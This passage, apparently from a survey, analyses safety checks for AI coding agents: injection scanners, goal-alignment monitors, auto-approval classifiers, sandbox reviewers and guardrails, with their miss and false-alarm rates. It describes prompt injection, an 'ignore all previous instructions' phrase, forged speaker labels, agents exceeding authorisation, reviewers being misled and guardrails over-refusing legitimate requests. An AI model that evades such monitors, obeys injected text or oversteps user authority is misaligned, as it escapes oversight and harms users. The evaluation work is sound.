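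The team also told GPT-4 not to copy any known implementation, and concluded that the model showed no awareness of when it was generating code under restrictive licences.

### A copied function with new names

Suppose a GPL project contains this function, which shortens a row of pixels by grouping neighbours of similar brightness:

```python
def compress_row(pixels, tolerance):
    runs = []
    for pixel in pixels:
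        if runs and abs(pixel - runs[-1][0]) <= tolerance:
            runs[-1][1] += 1
        else:
            runs.append([pixel, 1])
    return [(length, pixel) for pixel, length in runs]
```

A model might reproduce it with different names:

```python
def pack_line(row, margin):
    out = []
    for v in row:
        if out and abs(v - out[-1][0]) <= margin:
            out[-1][1] += 1
        else:
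            out.append([v, 1])
    return [(n, v) for v, n in out]
```

The original has 185 characters without spaces, enough for a 150-character match. But the longest string the two versions share is only 15 characters, `[-1][1]+=1else:`. A check for exact matches would find nothing, although the two functions do the same thing in the same way.

The check could catch this copy by replacing every name with the same placeholder before it breaks up the text. The two functions would then be identical. But a loop that adds up prices would also become identical to one that adds up exam scores, so idioms would cause more false alarms.

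Colombo and colleagues measured code similarity by comparing both the sequence of code elements and the individual characters. GPT-4's version of one method scored 1.0 on the first comparison, which used the plagiarism detector JPlag, but 0.86 on the second. GitHub does not define a near match, so we can't tell whether Copilot's Block setting would catch the renamed pixel function.

More extensive rewriting is even harder to trace. *Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on whole projects that coding agents had rewritten. The best detector that could process the full benchmark had an AUC of only 0.66, where 0.5 is chance.

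### Finding the right licence

Even a correct match can show the wrong licence. GitHub reports the licence it detects for the repository, but individual files can have different licences. If someone has put a GPL file into an MIT project, the developer may see only the MIT licence and wrongly think that attribution is enough.

The same problem affects attempts to keep copyleft code out of training data. Xu and colleagues found copyleft files in StarCoder's training data even though its makers had excluded copyleft repositories. The makers of its successor, StarCoder2, checked individual files, and none of the model's 13 strikingly similar completions in *LiCoEval* came from copyleft code. According to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), automatic licence detection can still exclude acceptable code and let restricted code through.

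In *CodeGenLink*, Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately a Copilot extension identifies the licences of similar code it finds on the web. For a GitHub link, the extension checks the repository's licence record and then looks for a licence file. For Stack Overflow, it uses the site's standard licence, and on most other pages it searches for the names of known licences.

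The extension found a licence for 240 of 541 links (44%), and reviewers judged 223 of those licences correct (93%). Errors often arose when a web page's content had one licence and its code had another. Many of the links without a result led to blogs and tutorials that did not clearly state a licence.

Bifolco and colleagues also tested how well the extension filtered out irrelevant links. With a clone detector set to its loosest threshold, 88% to 90% of the links the extension showed were relevant. At the strictest threshold, all of them were. They could not measure recall because no dataset pairs generated code with its true sources.

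Code for which a check finds no licence may not be free to use, because the author normally keeps the rights that copyright law provides. Such a match can be harder to resolve than one under the GPL, which sets conditions for reuse.

### A text match and a finding of infringement

A match check can show that two pieces of code are similar, but whether one infringes the other's copyright is a legal question. Xu and colleagues explain that a claim generally requires access to the earlier work as well as substantial similarity. Striking similarity can establish copying when there is no direct evidence of access. Copyright protects the particular way a program expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. A match check can therefore flag a FizzBuzz program that doesn't infringe and miss the renamed pixel function, which might.

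Similar text alone cannot show that the model used a particular source. AWS blurs the distinction between similarity and use when it says that references include information about "the source Amazon Q used to generate a recommendation".

*Doe v. GitHub*, the best-known lawsuit over code from AI assistants, has not resolved when such code infringes copyright. Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, alleging that Copilot sometimes reproduces their code without the required attribution or licence terms. Their remaining claims were for breach of contract and for violating section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits removing or altering copyright information such as an author's name.

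On 16 September 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the DMCA claim. It reasoned that Copilot, as the programmers had described it, generates new code from statistical patterns and does not remove information from an existing copy. Under the ruling, the output need not be identical to the original, and minor cosmetic changes would not necessarily defeat a claim. *Generated, Not Copied* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Khurana & Khurana, explains that the programmers might have had a stronger case if Copilot retrieved stored code and displayed it without the notices.

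The court accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of Copilot reproducing their code, which gave them the right to bring the claim. Khurana & Khurana report that the programmers' allegations of this risk relied partly on GitHub's own feature for detecting duplicates.

According to National Law Review's *New Code, Old Rules*, the court expressly declined to decide whether Copilot's output infringes copyright, and the contract claims are still pending in the district court. The programmers had forfeited the argument that the companies unlawfully removed copyright information from their training data, so the court did not consider it. Khurana & Khurana's analysis, dated 3 December 2026, mentions no later ruling.

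When GitHub made code referencing generally available, it extended its indemnity, a promise to cover certain legal claims, to Copilot Business and Enterprise customers who allow matches and comply with the cited licences. Customers who block matches already had this protection. Read literally, the compliance condition would require a customer whose code matches a GPL-licensed version of FizzBuzz, a simple programming exercise, to comply with the GPL or delete the code.

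## Checks for agents that read repositories and run commands

Most of the checks so far examine one request or one finished program. A coding agent may open dozens of files, search the web, install packages and run tests before it finishes a task. Every file, web page and command result it reads is a new input that could contain an injected instruction. Its outputs include commands and commits as well as code. A bad command can do damage as soon as it runs, so some checks have to run before each action.

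### How false alarms build up

Suppose a check wrongly flags 1% of acceptable steps, and a task has 50 steps, all of them acceptable. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.395, or about 40%.

If a check wrongly flags 1% of an agent's steps, a 50-step task will average half a false alarm, whether or not errors on different steps are independent. In practice, the errors probably cluster. For example, if a project has an unusual deployment script, the check may flag it every time the agent runs it. The share of tasks with a false alarm could be as low as 1%, if the check always gets all 50 steps of a task wrong together, or as high as 50%, if no task ever has more than one false alarm.

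A test can avoid this assumption by counting errors per task. *StepShield* (2026) has detectors examine agents' work one step at a time, but records only the first flag in each task. It calculates the false positive rate from 108 complete, harmless tasks.

### PromptGuard 2 and the text an agent reads

PromptGuard 2, LlamaFirewall's input scanner, is a small classifier that looks for explicit injection phrases, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. It scans the user's prompts and any text that tools return. If it flags a web page, LlamaFirewall removes the page before the agent reads it.

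The larger version, with 86 million parameters, caught 97.5% of English jailbreak prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. The smaller one, with 22 million, caught 88.7%. On a data-centre graphics processor, the larger version takes about 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens and the smaller takes about 19. Scanning a source file of 5,000 tokens in ten sections, one after another, would take about 0.9 seconds with the larger version and 0.2 seconds with the smaller.

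The first PromptGuard was also designed to detect subtler attempts to change an agent's goal. Chennabasappa and colleagues found that this caused too many false alarms, because the classifier had no information about what the user wanted. Repositories contain many legitimate instructions. For example, a guide for contributors might say to delete the build folder and reinstall every package, and whether that would divert the agent depends on its task. The team therefore limited the second version to detecting explicit phrases. They also expanded the training data and changed the training objective, so the narrower scope explains only part of the improvement.

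In AgentDojo, where injected instructions arrive in tool results, PromptGuard 2 alone reduced successful attacks by 57%.

### AlignmentCheck and the user's goal

After each action an agent takes, AlignmentCheck gives a large language model the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and reasoning, and the latest action. The model then judges whether that action serves the request. In one published example, a user asks an agent to visit two websites and send their owners feedback. AlignmentCheck passes the agent's visit to the first site but flags its next visit, to a site the user never mentioned. The two checks took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds. At that speed, checking 50 steps would add about a minute.

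AlignmentCheck caught over 80% of hijacked goals with either of two large Llama models, with a false positive rate below 4%. Llama 4 Maverick, the better-balanced of the two, caught 83% with a false positive rate of 2.5%. Smaller models raised more false alarms. If the 2.5% rate applied independently to each step, 72% of harmless 50-step tasks would have at least one false alarm. That would be a serious problem in the workflow Chennabasappa and colleagues describe, where a flag stops the agent immediately. They call AlignmentCheck experimental and recommend running it in full only for high-security uses.

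The test may also be a poor guide to performance on coding tasks, because its 600 scenarios took place in simulated phone apps such as a calendar and email. Half of them contained injected instructions. AlignmentCheck's prompt also tells the model to pass an action when in doubt. An agent that deletes too much while tidying a project is still pursuing the user's goal, so AlignmentCheck could easily let the deletion through.

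### PolicyGuard and company data

Developers can also leak data to the agent by pasting passwords, customer records or confidential plans into a prompt. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a check that screens each prompt before it reaches the coding model.

The company writes its policy in a plain text file. The 106-line version that Park and colleagues tested defines eight categories of sensitive content, explains when to allow, block or review a prompt, and gives 12 examples. A language model reads the policy and the prompt and returns a decision. Anyone who can edit the file can change the policy without retraining the model. PolicyGuard blocks the prompt if the model takes more than ten seconds or gives an unusable answer.

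The team generated 2,000 prompts in four languages and set aside 927 for a final test. PolicyGuard blocked 355 of the 368 sensitive prompts (96.5%) and wrongly blocked 17 of the 559 acceptable ones (3.0%). Seven of the 17 were about procedures, such as how to replace an API key, and contained no actual key. Another five contained realistic but invented values, which are hard to judge because the policy blocks test credentials in real formats but allows values that are obviously made up.

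About 40% of the test prompts were sensitive. If only 1% of a company's prompts were sensitive, about a quarter of the plain-language policy's blocks would be correct. A version of the policy in JSON, a structured data format, missed more sensitive prompts (7.3%) but wrongly blocked only 1.3% of acceptable ones, so about 42% of its blocks would be correct at the same company. Park and colleagues prefer the plain-language version, but a company with few sensitive prompts might reasonably choose the JSON version.

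The results also depend heavily on the model that applies the policy:

| Model | Sensitive prompts stopped | Acceptable prompts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 96.5% | 3.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89.7% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.4% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 14.7% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 86.4% to 96.5% for the four models, which leaves out the Llama result.

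PolicyGuard checks only what the developer types, one message at a time. Five of its 13 misses were prompts that referred to a credential without including it, such as a request to use the production key from the company's vault. An agent would fetch that key after PolicyGuard had approved the prompt.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve commands and file changes. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) warns that people stop paying close attention when they get so many. Auto mode replaces most of the requests with automatic checks. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default by 12 November.

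Auto mode scans files, web pages and command results for injected instructions. If it finds a likely injection, it adds a warning but still gives the agent the text. A false alarm therefore does less harm than in LlamaFirewall, which removes the page.

It then sorts the agent's actions into three tiers:

1. Read-only actions, and those the user has specifically allowed, run without further checks.
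2. File edits inside the project also run without further checks, because the developer can review them through version control.
3. A classifier judges everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read. This keeps the agent from arguing for a bad action and keeps injected text away from the classifier. AlignmentCheck, by contrast, relies on the agent's reasoning. Because auto mode's classifier doesn't see command results, it can't always tell whether the agent looked up a detail, such as a job number, or made it up.

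The first stage of the classifier gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reasons about the action before deciding whether to block it. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 actions from its staff's sessions, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the two stages together 0.4%. Over 50 independent checks, adding the second stage would reduce the chance of at least one wrongly blocked action from 99% to 18%.

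The second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions that the classifier missed from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic measured this on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, for example by deleting remote branches when asked to clean up old ones. With so few cases, the true rate with the second stage could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

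When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops and asks the user. A false positive therefore usually leads to one retry, which makes low precision tolerable. If 1 in 1,000 actions were dangerous, a batch of 10,000 would contain 10 dangerous actions. The classifier would block about 8 of them, along with 40 acceptable ones.

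At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if each session had about 26 classified actions, a false positive rate of 0.4% would by itself cause blocks in about 10% of sessions.

### Later tests of auto mode

The miss rate varies enormously with the test:

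| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real sessions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Not given |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 81.0% | Not given |
| Ji and colleagues, classified actions only | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Anthropic, clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not given |
| Apollo Research, synthetic attacks | 7% | Not given |

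In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues tested auto mode on 128 requests they wrote, in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, acceptable extent or level of risk was not. About 37% of the resulting actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which auto mode does not send to the classifier. Among the actions it did judge, the classifier had high rates of both wrongly allowing and wrongly blocking them, so making it stricter would not have solved the problem. Ji and colleagues chose difficult cases and do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic has changed the classifier since the April test.

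Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers that replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests, the rejection rate was only about 5%. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than developers who are. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that routine human approval is a weak safeguard.

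Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks before and after Anthropic improved it. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic does not say whether the changes also caused more false alarms.

### Judging a command by its effects

The text of a command may not show what it will do. For example, `make clean` normally deletes files left over from building a program, but what it deletes depends on the project's build file. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which the command also deletes the source code.

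The Caper system saves a copy of the agent's working environment and runs the command in an isolated container without network access. It records which files the command changed, whether it read any passwords or keys, and where it tried to connect. A language model compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves them, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

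Wu, Chen and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which a project tool damages a file while doing its job, and on 102 harmless copies with the same user request and command.

| Approval method | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless copies blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model without the record of effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
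| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the record, Caper's model prevented much of the harm but also blocked most of the harmless copies, because it couldn't tell them from the harmful tasks. The researchers ran auto mode with a different classifier model from Anthropic's, so its figures are better evidence about the design than about the product. The tasks are also built to hide the harm. On a broader set of 682 tasks, replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper reduced the share that ended in harm from 14.8% to 10.0%.

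Caper took a median of 3.2 seconds per approval, about as long as its model needed without the record. Its main limitation is that restoring a copy cannot undo effects outside the container, such as a change to a remote database, so Caper has to block or simulate network access during the trial run.

### Checking only at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, needs fewer checks because it does most of its work in a sandbox. There it can edit the project and run commands, but by default it cannot use the network or change files elsewhere. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that decides, in place of the user, whether Codex may cross these limits.

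*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Auto-review judged 720 of them and denied 7. Codex found another way to continue after 4 of the denials and asked the user after the other 3. Even if all 7 denials were mistakes, a task with 50 actions would have about a 3% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming false alarms are independent of each other.

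In a separate sample, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% are false positives only if the users were right to approve them, and Anthropic's study suggests that people often approve dangerous commands.

Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic actions that went beyond the user's wishes. It caught 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection in three categories of attack, but this fell to 90.2% when the test also included deleting and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the additional misses too minor to block. They also warn that testers misled the reviewer, and that it never examines what happens inside the sandbox. Most of the harm in Wu, Chen and colleagues' tests would occur there.

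In an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tested how well Auto-review protects against prompt injection. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded without Auto-review and 5.83% with it. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test is weak evidence of what auto mode adds. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, and OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

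### Scans before a pull request

Coding agents often deliver their work as a pull request, a proposed change that someone can review before it becomes part of the project. Since October 2025, GitHub has automatically scanned the code written by Copilot's agent before the agent finishes its pull request. GitHub now also scans code from other agents, including Claude and Codex (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026).

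Copilot's agent runs the project's own tests, according to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026). It also runs three scans. CodeQL looks for vulnerabilities in the code, a second scan checks new packages against a database of known malware and serious vulnerabilities, and a third looks for passwords and keys. The agent tries to fix any problems before it finalises the pull request. Administrators can turn off individual scans, for instance if CodeQL takes too long on a large project.

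GitHub says the scans have prevented hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities, but it does not report how many it scanned for, how many findings were wrong or how many flaws the scans missed. CodeQL found only 34% of the flaws in Firouzi and Ghafari's test of GPT-4o's programs, so a clean result can still leave many flaws for a human reviewer to find. GitHub requires a person to review and merge the Copilot agent's work, and the user who requested the pull request cannot approve it.

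OpenAI uses a language model to review every pull request in its internal repositories, according to a talk by one of its researchers, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. Several times, the researcher dismissed a comment from the model as wrong, then found after an hour's investigation that it was right. Measuring the false positive rate by developers' first reactions would have counted those comments as errors.

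## How coverage and false positives compare when layers are combined

Most layered systems act as soon as any one check fires, so an extra check can catch harm that the others miss, but it can also stop acceptable work that they would have allowed.

### How errors combine

Suppose check *i* misses a share *mᵢ* of harmful items and wrongly flags a share *fᵢ* of acceptable ones. If the system blocks whenever any check fires, and the checks make their errors independently, then

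combined miss rate = *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ

combined false positive rate = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) … (1 − *f*ₙ).

For example, three checks that each miss 20% of harmful items and wrongly flag 3% of acceptable ones would together miss 0.8% and wrongly flag 8.7%. If 1% of items were harmful, precision would fall from 21% with one check to 10% with all three.

Miss rates shrink like this only when all the checks can detect the same harm. Suppose the three checks are an intent classifier, an injection scanner and a code analyser, and an innocent request leads to code with an SQL injection flaw. The first two checks always miss this flaw because the request contains nothing for them to detect, so the combined miss rate is the analyser's 20%. An innocent request that leads to secure code still has to pass all three checks, with an 8.7% chance of a false alarm. Adding checks for new harms widens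 coverage, but legitimate users have to pass every check, even though only one may be able to detect a given harm.

Checks that look for the same harm often make the same mistakes. In Firouzi and Ghafari's test, at least one of CodeQL and Semgrep caught about 58% of the vulnerable programs, compared with the roughly 70% expected if the two tools had missed flaws independently.

However much the errors overlap, the combined miss rate cannot exceed the lowest miss rate of any single check. The combined false positive rate is at least the highest single rate and at most the sum of the rates. For the three checks in the first example, the combined miss rate is therefore between 0% and 20%, and the combined false positive rate is between 3% and 9%.

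A system can also block only when two checks agree, as Claude Code's auto mode does with its two stages. If the checks' errors are independent, both the false positive rates and the recalls multiply, so the system raises fewer false alarms than either check alone but misses more harm.

### LlamaFirewall's combined test

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck separately and together, so the formulas can be compared with real results. They used recordings of ten language models working through the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, both normally and with malicious instructions hidden in the text that tools returned.

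The researchers treated a run as stopped if either scanner fired at any point in the recording. Stopping an attacked run counted as a successful defence, while stopping a normal run meant losing a task that the agent had completed. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published results.

| When the system stops a run | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed | Successful attacks stopped | Completed tasks lost |
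|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 17.6% | 47.7% | None | None |
| PromptGuard fires | 7.5% | 47.0% | 57% | 1.5% |
| AlignmentCheck fires | 2.9% | 43.1% | 84% | 9.7% |
| Either fires | 1.75% | 42.7% | 90% | 10.6% |
| Either fires, if errors were independent | 1.2% | 42.4% | 93% | 11.1% |
| Both fire | 8.7% | 47.4% | 51% | 0.6% |

PromptGuard missed 43% of the attacks that would have succeeded without a scanner, and AlignmentCheck missed 16%. If their misses were independent, the two together would have missed 7%, cutting the attack success rate to 1.2%. They actually missed 10%, so their misses overlapped more than independence would predict. PromptGuard missed 61% of the attacks that got past AlignmentCheck, compared with 43% overall.

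One possible reason is that some injected instructions are hard for both scanners to detect. An instruction in ordinary language contains no suspicious phrase for PromptGuard to detect, and if the requested action is close to the user's task, AlignmentCheck may not detect a change of goal.

The false alarms also overlap, though the numbers are small. The published rates correspond to 463 completed tasks out of 970. PromptGuard would have stopped 7 of these, AlignmentCheck 45, and the two together 49, so they shared 3 false alarms. If their errors were independent, they would have shared fewer than one on average.

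Whether adding AlignmentCheck to PromptGuard is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an agent performs 10,000 tasks and 100 of them contain an injected instruction. At AgentDojo's rates, PromptGuard would prevent about 10 successful attacks and lose about 71 legitimate tasks, or 7 tasks for each attack prevented. Adding AlignmentCheck would prevent about 6 more attacks and lose about 430 more tasks, or 74 for each additional attack prevented. That tradeoff could make sense for an agent that controls a bank's production systems, but few developers would accept it for routine programming.

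AlignmentCheck's recall was almost the same on AgentDojo (84%) as in Meta's own test (83%), but it raised false alarms much more often on AgentDojo, wrongly flagging 9.7% of the completed tasks, compared with 2.5% of the harmless scenarios in Meta's test.

A live system could do better or worse than the results from these recordings. LlamaFirewall normally removes a page that PromptGuard flags, and the agent might still complete its task without the page. But the test counted an attack as stopped even if the scanner flagged it only after the harmful action.

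All the attacks also used the same basic approach, and Chennabasappa and colleagues warn that PromptGuard alone may not be enough against more varied attacks. An attacker who knows about the scanners could write an injection that targets AlignmentCheck's model as well as the agent. To reduce this risk, the team withholds tool outputs from AlignmentCheck and suggests scanning its input with PromptGuard first. But text that PromptGuard misses would then be more likely to reach AlignmentCheck, so the two scanners could miss more of the same attacks than they did in the test.

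### AlquistCoder with and without guardrails

Kobza and colleagues compared the complete AlquistCoder system with its coding model alone on three parts of CyberSecEval 2.

| Measure | Model alone | With guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code on instruction tasks | 92.59% | 94.01% |
| Secure code on completion tasks | 89.17% | 89.46% |
| Legitimate cybersecurity requests refused | 3.87% | 12.0% |

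The guardrails produced only a tiny gain in secure code, but they raised refusals from 29 to 90 on the 750-request refusal test.

Kobza and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the input guardrail. This fits the design, since the output classifier sends code back for a rewrite and does not refuse requests. To account for the increase, the input guardrail must have refused at least 8.1% of the requests. The most it could have refused is 12%, which would include everything the model would have refused alone. If the guardrail and the model refused requests independently, the guardrail's refusal rate would be about 8.5%, far above its error rate on the contest's own legitimate requests.

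Kobza and colleagues defend the higher refusal rate as deliberate caution. In their own test, the system rarely refused benign requests in conversations that had earlier turned malicious, so they suggest that the contest and CyberSecEval may differ on which requests count as harmful. They also note that some models with low refusal rates often help attackers. GPT-4 refused 4.13% of the legitimate requests but complied with 28% of requests for help with cyberattacks.

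The comparison doesn't show how often the 8-billion-parameter model helps attackers with and without the classifier. It would be a good argument for the guardrails if AlquistCoder's own model had the same weakness. The classifier greatly reduced malicious assistance from the smaller AlquistCoder model, but the larger model may benefit less if it already refuses most malicious requests.

Testing the two guardrails separately would also help. If the small security gain comes from the output classifier, a developer could keep that classifier and remove the input classifier. Refusals would then fall back towards 3.87%, but the system would rely entirely on the coding model to refuse malicious requests.

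### One reasoning model or several checks

The PurpCode team argues for putting most of the protection into one model that has learned the security rules and reasons about them before it answers. In slides about the project, Liu and colleagues say that intent classifiers and output analysis generalise poorly, are easy to evade, refuse too many benign requests and make a system harder to deploy.

The strongest argument in the slides is that safety training comes with a model when someone downloads it, whereas the checks a company puts around its own assistant can be left out. According to the slides, insecure code can also result from a benign request. This is a good reason not to rely on an intent classifier, but it isn't an argument against checking the finished code.

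AlquistCoder's results support the complaint about refusals, but a reasoning model can also refuse too much. PurpCode's 32-billion-parameter model did not answer 7.3% of the legitimate requests in CyberSecEval, while AlquistCoder's model without guardrails refused 3.87%. The teams used different judges, so these figures don't show which model is better.

Both approaches do worse against new attacks. AlquistCoder's intent classifier blocked far fewer prompts from rival teams than from the team's own attack program, though many of the rivals' prompts were ordinary programming requests. PurpCode's contest model did much worse on attacks from the third tournament than on those from the first.

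PurpCode also had more trouble with attacks spread over several messages. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the 32-billion-parameter model resisted 99.8% of plain malicious requests and 87.8% of attacks from ActorAttack, a multi-turn method. Claude Sonnet 4's resistance rate against ActorAttack is 70.7% in the paper but 95.6% in the slides, so it is unclear which model did better.

PurpCode's contest entry applied simple text rules to the model's input and output, partly because the model's original conversation format used easily guessed labels for each speaker. An attacker could imitate those labels to make the model treat the attacker's text as its own earlier reply. The team adopted a less predictable format and added a rule to catch imitations. It makes sense to run this check outside the model, because the forged text would otherwise become part of what the model reasons about.

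The table shows how much the rules added after training.

| Attacks from | Defended by the model | Added by the rules | Share of remaining failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament 1 | 97.7% | 0.8 points | 35% |
| Tournament 2 | 97.8% | 1.3 points | 59% |
| Tournament 3 | 81.3% | 1.0 point | 5% |

The rules removed a sizeable share of the few failures that remained on older attacks but did very little against the newest ones, where the team most needed help. They had little effect on other test scores, which fell by 0.6 and 0.4 points on two coding tests and rose by 0.3 points on security questions.

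Chennabasappa and colleagues argue for separate checks because training can give a model general principles but can't prevent prompt injection or a change of goal once the model is in use. They cite an experiment in which other researchers trained a model to give some sources of instructions priority over others. The model obeyed the right sources more often, but still broke the order of priority fairly often when the format of harmless text changed.

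Separate checks are also easier to inspect and update. A developer who can write a text pattern or a prompt can add a scanner to LlamaFirewall the same day, without retraining the agent's model. This matters when a company needs to enforce a private policy or respond to a newly discovered attack.

Checking the output also helps. The agents in Sun and colleagues' test recognised most of the flaws in code they had just written, and Columbia's output guard stopped more than half of the malicious answers that reached it.

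Separate components can miss the same flaws. AlquistCoder's coding model and output classifier were both trained on examples that CodeGuru had checked, so both are likely to miss the flaws that CodeGuru misses. A team can make the errors more independent by using different training data, or by testing the finished program instead of scanning it again.

The evidence supports training the model well first and then adding checks for its remaining weaknesses. AlquistCoder's trained model produced insecure code on only about 7% of instruction tasks, so a later check had little room to improve on it. A prompt-injection scanner or a company-data check can do more, because even a well-trained model may lack the information it needs to recognise the problems these checks look for.

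### How the Nova tournaments scored safety and usefulness

The Nova challenge tested both approaches against opponents who kept changing their attacks. In each of the three tournaments, five attacking systems faced five defending systems. Each pair had 200 scored conversations, for a total of 5,000 per tournament, and each conversation had up to five prompts and five answers. From the second tournament on, attackers also had 200 unscored conversations with each defender to look for weaknesses.

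CodeGuru scanned the Python code in every answer. If it found a flaw of at least medium severity, the attacker won the conversation. Otherwise, the attacker won only if a majority of three human cybersecurity experts judged that the defender had helped with a malicious request.

To discourage attackers from repeating one successful prompt, Sahai and colleagues also reduced an attacker's score if the wording of its successful conversations varied little. In one match in the third tournament, an attacker succeeded in 19% of conversations but scored only 11.42 because its wording diversity was 60.14%.

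A defender's score depended on its average defence rate *D* and its utility *U*, both in percent:

score = *D* × (*U*/100)⁴.

The organisers measured utility with separate tests of how well the system answered security questions, solved coding problems and helped with realistic programming tasks. They scored each result as a percentage of the original model's, capped at 100%, so a team could not make up for weak security by improving the model's programming. After the second tournament, they disguised some harmless coding problems with simple versions of the attackers' techniques, which made the tests better at exposing systems that refused anything that looked like an attack.

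For the team that defended 87.1% of its conversations in the first tournament but had a utility of only 74.66%, the score was

87.1 × 0.7466⁴ = 87.1 × 0.3107 = 27.06.

The team finished fourth out of five despite having the second-best defence rate. It would have scored 65.0 and come third if the organisers had multiplied by utility instead of utility to the fourth power. Choosing the exponent therefore means judging how much usefulness an assistant may give up to be safer.

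Under this formula, an extra guardrail that multiplies utility by *u* raises the score only if it multiplies the defence rate by more than 1/*u*⁴. A guardrail that lowers utility by 1% therefore has to improve the defence rate by about 4% in relative terms, for example from 80% to 83.3%.

AlquistCoder's guardrails reduced the share of CyberSecEval's legitimate security requests that the system did not refuse from 96.13% to 88%. If the contest had measured utility only with these requests, the guardrails would have multiplied utility by 0.915 and the score by 0.70. A team defending 70% of conversations would have needed to defend nearly 100% to make up for that. The classifier made few mistakes on the contest's own tests, so using it lowered the score much less there.

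PurpCode's text rules probably did not lower its utility score on the contest's two coding tests or its security questions. Utility was capped at the original model's level, and the system still scored above that level on all three tests with the rules in place.

### What changed during the contest

The totals below combine the published results for all five defenders. Each average gives every defender equal weight.

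| | Tournament 1 | Tournament 2 | Tournament 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with vulnerable code | 967 | 1,378 | 1,039 |
| Conversations with malicious help | 587 | 237 | 178 |
| Average defence rate | 68.8% | 67.3% | 73.2% |
| Average utility | 89.8% | 97.1% | 98.4% |

Between the first and third tournaments, the number of conversations in which a defender gave malicious help fell by 70%, while the number with vulnerable code rose by 7%. Sahai and colleagues think vulnerable code is harder to prevent because the model has to write a working program and get the security details right, rather than just learn which requests to refuse.

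The attackers also changed, putting more effort into obtaining vulnerable code as the contest went on, so the higher total does not mean that the defenders became worse at writing secure code. The counting method also makes malicious help look rarer than it was. The human experts saw only conversations in which CodeGuru had found no flaw, so a conversation with both vulnerable code and malicious help counted only as vulnerable code.

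Sahai and colleagues saw large changes in the rankings between tournaments and believe this was partly because teams trained on previous attacks. Successful attacks gave the defenders more examples to learn from, and defenders that did badly received more examples of their own failures. High recall on past attacks may therefore be a poor predictor of recall on later ones.

CodeGuru's most common findings in the third tournament were resource leaks (1,221 findings), where a program fails to release something such as an open file, and operating-system command injection (1,180). Together they made up 57% of the findings in the ten most common categories. An analyser with good rules for these two would have helped a lot in the contest, but it would do much less for a company whose main risk is showing one customer another customer's records.

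Defence and utility both improved over the three tournaments, which supports the view of Sahai and colleagues that secure programming and usefulness do not have to conflict. The lowest utility rose from 74.66% in the first tournament to 95.33% in the third, which suggests that much of the early loss was avoidable.

In the final, four attackers and four defenders played another tournament. Eight expert judges, working in pairs, then attacked the defending systems by hand and assessed their usefulness. The judges chose the winners after discussing both rounds. The runner-up AlquistCoder team said in an interview in Czech Technical University's *CTU's team AlquistCoder places second in Amazon Nova AI Challenge finals* that the organisers had not yet released the detailed scores, and that it could not tell exactly where PurpCorn-PLAN's winning model had done better.

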